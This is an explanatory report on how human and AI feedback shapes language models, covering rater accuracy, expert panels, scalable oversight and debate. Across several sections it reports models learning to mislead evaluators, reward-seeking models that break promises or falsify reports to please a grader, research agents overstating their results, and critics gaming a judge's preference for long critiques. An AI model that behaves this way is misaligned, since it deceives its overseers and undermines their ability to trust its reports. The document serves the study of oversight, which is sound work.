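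Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Users who never leave hearts also got the changed chatbot.

The reward model predicted heart reactions well. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions. But hearts were a weak measure of quality. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for refusing a request it should have refused.

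Meta gave user signals a smaller role when it built AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a project described in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Meta still used two user signals, thumbs-up reactions and whether people kept chatting, to help select examples for the model to imitate. Seven of the eight released versions increased engagement. Since engagement was the goal, these results don't show whether users were better informed or better off.

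### Do models learn to mislead their evaluators?

A developer who knows to look for flattery or needless goodbyes can find them, but it would be harder to notice that a model had become better at making wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in two small models.

One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. They also hired 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups saw outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose. The table also shows the false-positive rate,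 the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on votes from a public website | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

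The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

Researchers have often cited this study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but a later check found serious problems with the training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the passage and could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

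Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the reward model based on public votes. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full passage.

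They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems. They don't dispute the general risk, and consider it better established for training on user feedback than on annotators' judgments.

A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that real judges with little time can't check long sources either. These are reasonable grounds for hiding the passage from the reward model, but less convincing ones for hiding most of it from the model that had to answer the questions.

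The human results are weak evidence about RLHF in general, but they still show that evaluators can become less accurate after a model trains against a reward that can't check the facts. Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed, so they didn't test whether evaluators would have caught more errors with an hour per answer, or with help such as a debate between AI systems.

### Public leaderboards

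The public votes in that study came from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks models by these votes. A high ranking attracts press coverage and customers, so developers have a reason to please voters even if they never use the votes as a reward in training.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million of these contests among 243 models and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

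Publishing only the highest score inflates the result even if all versions are equally good. If 27 such versions each receive a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this error, but they would also help the company find the version that best suits the voters' tastes.

The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test of similar questions.

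Doing better on questions that people ask isn't a fault, but a developer who sees the model climb the ranking may mistake this for an improvement in general quality. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing their own model less often than others. They recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many private versions a company can test.

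### When a model learns to follow its grader

Beyond any single flaw, reinforcement learning might teach a model the general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, and in those cases a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-aligned one.

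The researchers separated the two by teaching models that the grader and the developer disagreed:

1. Take saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.
2. Train one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who insist on honesty.
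3. Train another copy on documents that reverse these preferences.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare their behavior.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its work. Copies of an early version of o3 broke the promise in 40% of attempts when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and in 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. Copies of a late version broke it in 87% and 9% of attempts, respectively. During training, the model's behavior had come to depend far more on what the grader was said to prefer. The late version broke the promise in most attempts even before it saw any of the documents.

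A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless programming habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. But the trend was clear on only two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

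The grader in these documents was an automated program, so the study doesn't show that quick human ratings cause reward-seeking. It also raises a concern about deep feedback, since a model that behaves well because it has learned to satisfy careful experts may behave differently when it treats a hurried rater as its grader.

### The case for learning from users anyway

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that people ask chatbots about subjects that hired annotators may know little about, and that users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions. Han and colleagues add that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users.

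Users also expose failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI failed to identify GPT-4o's sycophancy through its tests and experts, but recognized it within about two days of the full release, partly from user feedback. This is a strong reason to collect and read such feedback, but a weaker reason to use it as a reward. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people who judge answers to their own questions reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, because they hold the misconceptions in their questions.

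If the main problem is carelessness, developers can try to identify the careless users. Cai and Li's method shows people answers from two different models, one generally better than the other. Suppose attentive users prefer the better model's answer with probability $\mu$. A user with attentiveness $\eta$, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive, then picks it with probability

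$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 70% and a user picks the better model's answer 60% of the time, that user's estimated attentiveness is 0.5. The developer can train only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness exceeds some threshold. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons, which helps filter a much larger set of quick user labels.

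The method needs many choices from each user. After 20 choices, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so it is hard to tell an attentive user from someone clicking at random. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it can also discount the wrong people when most raters share a bias. If most users prefer a flattering model, for example, it can discount the few who prefer a blunt one.

Using trained annotators doesn't prevent over-optimization either. Nie and colleagues got their reward mainly from such annotators, yet the twelfth version of their model over-optimized against it. On prompts from real users, their reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On prompts from internal testing, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, about the same share of people engaged, but those who did engaged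 2.9% less. The researchers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

Richer feedback can delay this. Ye and Benton found that graders trained only on scores failed sooner than those trained on critiques, but the critique-trained graders also needed regular updates. With a very small panel, the model may also learn one member's personal preferences. If one of three pharmacists rewards long lists of rare side effects, the model may start adding such lists to every answer. Developers can guard against this by keeping some experts out of training and asking them only to judge the finished model, though these experts could miss the problem if they like the lists too.

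## How does the balance change as tasks get harder?

Training on quick ratings does the most damage when raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one. Raters have this problem more often as tasks get harder. But tasks can be hard to judge for different reasons, and hiring experts helps with only some of them.

### Three kinds of difficulty

Sometimes the judge lacks the knowledge to recognize a mistake. A user who has never heard of drug interactions sees nothing wrong when a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen overlooks one, while a pharmacist notices within seconds.

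Sometimes the judge has the knowledge but not the time. Suppose an AI agent changes 40 files in a company's software. Any competent programmer on the team could find a hidden flaw by reading the code, running tests and retracing what the agent did, but this might take a day.

Sometimes each output is easy to judge, but there are too many to review. Anyone can recognize a rude reply, for example, but a popular chatbot sends ten million messages in a day, which is more than any person can read.

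| What makes judging hard | What helps | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Specialists, or criteria that specialists write and others apply | More votes from people with the same gap in their knowledge |
| Too little time | More paid hours per item, automatic tests, dividing the work into parts | A specialist who gets the same few minutes |
| Too many outputs | Judging a sample, more raters, a reward model or AI grader | A more careful review of each item |

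Many tasks are hard in more than one way, and solving one problem can make another worse. For example, a developer who replaces crowdworkers with specialists on the same budget gets better-informed judgments, but fewer of them.

### Nine ordinary raters or one expert

Suppose ordinary raters earn \$20 an hour and need five minutes to decide whether an answer is acceptable. Nine of them cost \$15, the same as six minutes from an expert who charges \$150 an hour. The table compares these two options at three levels of difficulty. The accuracies of individual raters are invented, and the majority's accuracy is calculated from them with the formula used in the earlier example of five raters.

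| Task | One ordinary rater | Majority of nine | One expert | Ordinary accuracy at which the majority matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| Medium | 60% | 73% | 85% | 66% |
| Hard | 45% | 38% | 70% | 58% |

The crowd is better value on easy tasks, and the expert is better value on the two harder kinds. The expert's accuracy falls by 20 points from the easy tasks to the hard ones, while the majority's falls by 60. On the hard tasks, the developer would do better with one ordinary rater than with nine.

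Prices can change the result. If the expert needs an hour instead of six minutes, the same \$150 buys 90 ordinary ratings. On the medium tasks, the majority of those ratings would be right about 97% of the time, well above the expert's 85%.

But these figures assume that raters make mistakes independently, and that assumption matters more as the crowd grows. If their errors correlate at just 0.1, 90 votes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the majority's accuracy drops back to roughly 73%. Correlated errors can also erase the crowd's lead on easy tasks. At a correlation of 0.3, nine votes are equivalent to between two and three independent ones, and even three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time only match the expert's 90%.

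The example also assumes that all the tasks at one level are equally hard. Suppose ordinary raters' 60% accuracy on the medium tasks is an average of 80% on half of them and 40% on the rest. The majority of nine is then right on 98% of the easier half and 27% of the harder half, or 62% overall. If the developer can tell the halves apart, it can send the easier half to the crowd and the harder half to the expert. If the expert is right 85% of the time on both halves, overall accuracy is about 92% for the same money, better than using either alone.

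### Can time and web access replace knowledge?

Rein, Hou and colleagues tested this in *GPQA* (2023). People who had or were working toward PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry wrote difficult multiple-choice questions with four options. Others with the same training answered 65% correctly, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognized in hindsight. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could search the web freely and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

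Most comparisons of experts with crowdworkers leave open whether the experts did better just because they had more time or better tools. GPQA makes that explanation unlikely, because its non-experts had plenty of both. Nine of them together would have spent over four and a half hours on a single question.

The gap between experts and non-experts is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions in these sciences, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. The participants also had to find the answers themselves, whereas someone rating a model's answer can check the explanation that comes with it.

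GPQA is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test appeared, but by September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human experts on a subset of the hardest questions. On exam questions like these, experts no longer reliably provide better labels than the best models. They still have an advantage on long, open-ended work with no answer key.

### Close reading of real work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models each met 65% of the criteria on average. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected the work on every one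 of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it.

One of the mistakes would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone skimming the write-up would have seen a clear numerical result. To catch the mistake, a reader had to know that a low limit can cause such failures and take the time to check the setup.

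*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes Epoch's November tests of newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but on the hand-graded work Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

A developer who looked only at the index would have considered the two models about equal. The models couldn't have replaced the human graders either, because they rated their own output above better work by people. Still, the 17-point gap reflects one organization's tasks and taste, and another employer might have found a smaller gap or the opposite ranking.

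The tasks that need expert review also change as models improve. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. Its staff can spend the time saved on work that the models still get wrong.

Research papers take even longer to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, \$3,000 worth of model use and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

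The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal activity to detect unfamiliar data. When they failed, it concluded that no such method would work. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

Some AI reviewers had already read drafts of the papers. The most lenient one recommended accepting early versions, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The others were far more critical. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished document never recommended acceptance, even after many rounds of revision.

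The critical AI reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so the experts' main contribution was to recognize which flaws were fatal. The agents gave similar weight to the serious problems in the AI reviews, such as hand-picked test examples, and the many minor ones, so they added caveats when they should have started again. The study also can't show whether the AI reviewers can judge research, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about them.

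The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem is less likely to be specific to one model.

They chose the original authors because ordinary peer review is so inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are compatible because the conference accepts only about a quarter of submissions. If each committee accepts 25% of the papers and the other rejects half of those, they disagree on 12.5% plus 12.5%, or 25% of all submissions. But the better reviews took days, which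 is why the study covered only two papers.

Developers can sometimes get more use out of an expert's knowledge by buying a finished example of the work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's version of the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. Comparing two drawings probably takes less expertise than judging one alone, and the same professional example can be reused for every model tested later.

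A measurement can also replace some expert reading. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one the agents had never seen. The agents' write-ups overstated their success, but the researchers could measure the improvement directly, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Most open-ended work has no such single measure of success.

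### The market for expert raters

Developers have changed whom they hire as the work has become harder. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, maker of the Grok chatbot, had laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its data annotation team. xAI told staff it was scaling back general "AI tutor" roles and planned to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor and Surge that recruit programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Pay can reach \$150 an hour or more. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day. That averages about \$133 per person, less than an hour's pay at the top rate, so most must work short hours, earn much less than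 that rate, or both.

A workforce of 30,000 is still large. Developers have sought more expertise but not necessarily fewer people, and the work covers so many professions that they may need thousands of specialists just to have a few in each. The specialists also do more than rate answers. For example, the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench wrote criteria that an AI grader could apply to any number of models.

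These reports show where the money goes but not whether it produces better models. xAI's cuts don't prove that generalists' ratings were useless, since AI graders can now do much of the same work for less. Bianet also describes the specialists' jobs as precarious, which could affect the quality of their judgments. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept a small group of contractors and stayed in close contact with them. A lawyer who expects to lose a project at any moment has less opportunity and less reason to learn what the developer wants.

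### How much supervision can a developer afford?

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that people could judge almost any single AI action if they investigated it for long enough, but they don't have the resources to do this for every action. Shlegeris considers this a more central problem than actions nobody could understand, which discussions of scalable oversight often focus on.

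A developer has to oversee many actions and can spend only a limited amount on each, which limits how subtle a flaw reviewers can catch. They can miss a flaw that people are able to understand if finding it takes longer than they have. Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early models that are powerful but not much smarter than people. An AI project's entire budget would probably be enough to expose a dangerous action by such a model, but the amount available for each action might not be.

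How deep the feedback can be depends largely on how many labels a model needs. If a developer can pay for 10,000 hours of expert time and training requires a million labels, experts can spend 36 seconds on each. If 5,000 labels are enough, they can spend two hours on each. Shlegeris notes that if larger models learn more from each label during reinforcement learning, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. This fits with Mallen and Belrose's later finding that stronger models need fewer accurate labels, although their models learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning.

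Shlegeris also distinguishes between throughput, the number of judgments a developer can get, and latency, the time each one takes to arrive. Hiring ten times as many experts increases throughput tenfold, but a review that takes two days still takes two days. An agent waiting for permission to act sits idle during that time. During training, the delay means that experts are judging the behavior of an older version of the model, which is why Ye and Benton had to keep collecting fresh critiques.

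This view is encouraging for a small panel. If the experts could judge the work given enough time, the developer can improve their feedback by paying for more hours, giving them fewer items, or making each item quicker to check. A few experts can also be enough if the model needs only a few thousand labels, though their personal biases will affect all of them. Shlegeris admits that if an action is so subtle that reviewing it would cost more than the whole project, it makes no practical difference whether people could understand it in principle.

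### When no expert is good enough

Jan Leike's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* focuses more on what happens beyond that limit, when there are no better experts to hire and even the best human raters are weak supervisors of a stronger model.

Leike's evidence comes from the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues. On standard language tasks, the strong model often clearly outperformed the weak model that supplied its labels. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, it barely improved on the weak model. If human raters and future models are related in the same way, RLHF will produce models that perform far below their abilities. Leike presents this as an analogy, because people differ from small models in many ways. In the same talk, from around mid-2024, Leike said that human raters were not yet weak supervisors, since they could usually tell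 whether a chatbot's answer was good.

Judging work is also usually easier than producing it, so experts may be able to supervise a model for some time after it surpasses them. A mathematician can often follow a proof that she couldn't have found. Leike claims that AI alignment research is also easier to judge than to produce, even though it is hard to say what makes such research good. The advantage is smaller when checking the work means repeating most of it.

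If Leike is right, a panel of leading specialists will one day be in the position crowdworkers are in now. Hiring more experts wouldn't remove mistakes caused by a limit they all share, and giving them more time would eventually stop helping too. The developer would need to give the experts AI assistance or have them judge something simpler than the finished work.

The two views disagree mainly about when extra time stops being useful, and a developer can test this. It could give experts one, four or sixteen hours to review similar pieces of work and count the flaws they find. A larger budget will help if experts keep finding more flaws with more time, but not if the number levels off while serious flaws remain. Shlegeris calls for research on how the quality of human oversight depends on the resources spent on it, for example when people check code for deliberately hidden weaknesses.

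For this test, researchers need to know the flaws in advance so they can tell which ones the experts missed. Leike suggests tampering, which means deliberately adding a mistake to a model's output. Nobody has to know whether the original was perfect, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. If experts find 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their detection rate is about 80%, with a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points.

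That rate applies only to mistakes like the planted ones. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted mistakes resemble the ones models make naturally, and experts could do well on the test while missing subtler problems. As a next step, Leike proposes training models to plant flaws that are as serious and hard to notice as possible. The experts would then face something closer to a capable model trying to deceive them.

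## Can AI assistance or group discussion help non-experts judge hard work?

When reviewers keep missing serious flaws and a developer can't hire better reviewers, it can still make the job easier by giving them AI assistance or letting them pool what they know. Neither turns a layperson into a specialist, but checking one well-chosen claim may take much less knowledge and time than judging a whole piece of work.

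Researchers have proposed three main kinds of AI assistance, and each asks something different of the person.

| Method | What the AI does | What the person does | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Points out possible flaws | Checks whether each one is real | Deeper quick judgments, and less expert time spent searching |
| Task splitting | Does the work in small steps | Judges one step at a time | One deep judgment built from many shallow ones |
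| Debate | Argues for two opposing answers | Decides which side made the better case | Non-experts who can judge some questions beyond their knowledge |

### Critiques that point to flaws

A programmer might need a day to check the 40 files that the AI agent changed in the earlier example. If a second AI model writes that a function in the twelfth file deletes records before saving a copy, the programmer can open that file and check the claim within minutes. The programmer reads this critique before judging the work, whereas the pharmacist's critiques served as training data.

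*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes the early evidence. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and in AI-written code, but the AI critics also invented problems. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced answers that were harder to critique, so progress in AI doesn't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier.

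Suppose a critic lists ten possible flaws, four of them real, and each takes 15 minutes to check. The programmer finishes in two and a half hours instead of a day. But if the code contains six real flaws, a programmer who checks only the list will miss two. A layperson who can't tell the four real flaws from the six invented ones may gain nothing. Critiques therefore help most when the judge has the necessary knowledge but is short of time. They can make up for missing knowledge only when the claim is easy to look up, as with the warning about ibuprofen and lisinopril.

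### Splitting the work into parts

A rater who hasn't read a novel can't judge a summary of it. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by training a model to summarize short passages, then to summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. At each step, a rater could compare a summary with the short text it came from. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains a related proposal from 2018, iterated amplification, which trains a model on a hard question by combining answers to easier ones.

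Splitting lets quick judgments stand in for a deep one. It also saves expert time if non-experts can handle most of the parts.

However, small error rates add up. If a task has 20 parts and a rater judges each one correctly 95% of the time, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. If three independent raters vote on each part, the chance rises to about 86%.

Some flaws also aren't in any one part. The summary of every passage in a book can be accurate, yet leave out a minor event in chapter 2 that explains the ending. In a research paper, every experiment can be sound and still not support the conclusion. Someone has to judge how the parts fit together, which may be the hardest part of the task.

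### Debate between two AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game that two AI models play in front of a person:

1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The person decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

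In their example, two models debate where the judge should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward it. The first model then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, average temperatures, and many other points, but each model has an incentive to pick the one that matters most, so the judge has to follow only a single line of argument.

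The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both models is to be honest, and people can supervise models that know far more than they do. But if a skilled liar can usually confuse the judge, training will produce skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test by experiment.

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy was 59.4%, and it rose to 88.9% when two competing models chose which pixels to reveal. The models could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like. The researchers note that debate works only if the models can't fake the evidence they reveal.

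They also expected people to have too little time to judge every debate, so they proposed having a reward model judge most of them, as in RLHF.

### How much does the judge have to check?

In theory, very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of information a judge must read to settle a debate correctly. Suppose the question can be answered by a long calculation in which each step combines two earlier results. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other points to a single step and says it is wrong. The judge reads which step that is, its claimed result and its two inputs, and checks nothing else. For a calculation with $m$ steps, this takes at most

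$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. A calculation with a million steps needs about 23 bits, and one with a trillion steps needs about 43. The work grows a millionfold while the judge's share doesn't even double. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any question whose answer depends on all of a million bits of input, the judge must read about 20.

Most of those bits only identify which step the judge should check. The judge evaluates just that one tiny step, so the feedback is about as shallow as feedback can be, but it settles a question the judge could never have worked through alone.

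The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and never overlook an error, and that the judge never makes one. It also assumes that every step has a definite right answer, which isn't true of most of what an expert weighs when deciding whether a research plan is promising. The researchers leave open whether debates between real language models would be nearly this efficient. A newer theoretical paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), represents human judgment as a source that the debaters and the judge can consult, and looks for debates in which they rarely consult it.

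### When the debaters know something the judge doesn't

The first tests on people used reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

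For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story and argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. This setup, called consultancy, represents a bad case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell a true answer from a persuasive false one.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after questioning an adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage.

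*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with better AI debaters and over a thousand hours of human judging. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Judges who couldn't see the story | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In tests with AI judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making the adviser more persuasive lowered it. This supports the idea that persuasion does less damage when an opponent can respond.

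Both studies gave the debaters a story that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this mattered, using AI judges on nine tasks. When the judge couldn't see the source text, debate worked better than having the judge answer alone, but giving the judge the text worked better still. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in math and logic problems, debate had little or no advantage.

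A hidden story is a fair substitute for material that a person has no time to read, such as a contract of several hundred pages or the log of an agent's work over a week. The debaters find the passages that matter, and the judge reads only those. A hidden story is a poor substitute for physics that the judge couldn't follow even with unlimited time, so the early results support debate more as a remedy for lack of time than for lack of knowledge.

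The single adviser was also an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend. The judge then believed it about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When one side of a debate could choose its answer, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

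### What a critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information and let every participant argue for what it believed. A strong AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution and there was no critic.

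When the judges had a critic, their scores rose by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and didn't change for the other two. The score was macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 on correct solutions and on incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

The critic helped only when it was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Without a critic, one unsuccessful judge, a small open model from OpenAI, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarized the critic's claims. Human raters who trust an AI assistant too much could fail in the same way.

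When debate helped, approvals of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejections of correct ones stayed about the same. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. For the three successful pairs, a judge that saw only the critic's first statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with one that saw the full debate. A developer who only needs accurate labels can therefore use one independent critique instead of a full debate.

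The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the study can't show whether either would be enough alone. One of the gains also shrank from 14 points to 7 when the researchers used a simpler prompt. Still, a developer can easily test both conditions before paying for critiques. It needs a set of solutions that it already knows to be right or wrong, which it can use to test whether the critic judges them more accurately than the raters do and whether the raters check the critic's claims.

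### Training a model through debate

A judge that does well on existing answers can still fail once a model trains against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini model on competition math problems. A weaker Gemini model, which didn't change during training, supplied the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

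When the judge read solutions without critiques, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Its reward kept rising because it was learning to convince the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and the judge read each solution with a critique. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held up through many more steps of training. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without critiques.

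Two percentage points is a small gain. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer critiques. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every time. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but acknowledge that the limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining a point properly. Longer feedback can carry more information, but it also gives a model more room to manipulate a judge who mistakes length for quality.

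People can be manipulated too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that persuasive tricks of style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

### Can debate correct mistaken beliefs?

Judges in the story experiments had no opinion beforehand, whereas real raters often do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this with 507 people recruited online, none of them chosen for expertise. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical subjects, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research into them and lost interest. (It banned them.)

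Each participant chose between two such statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that defended one statement, true or false. Everyone then chose again.

| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Correct before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
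| Correct after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
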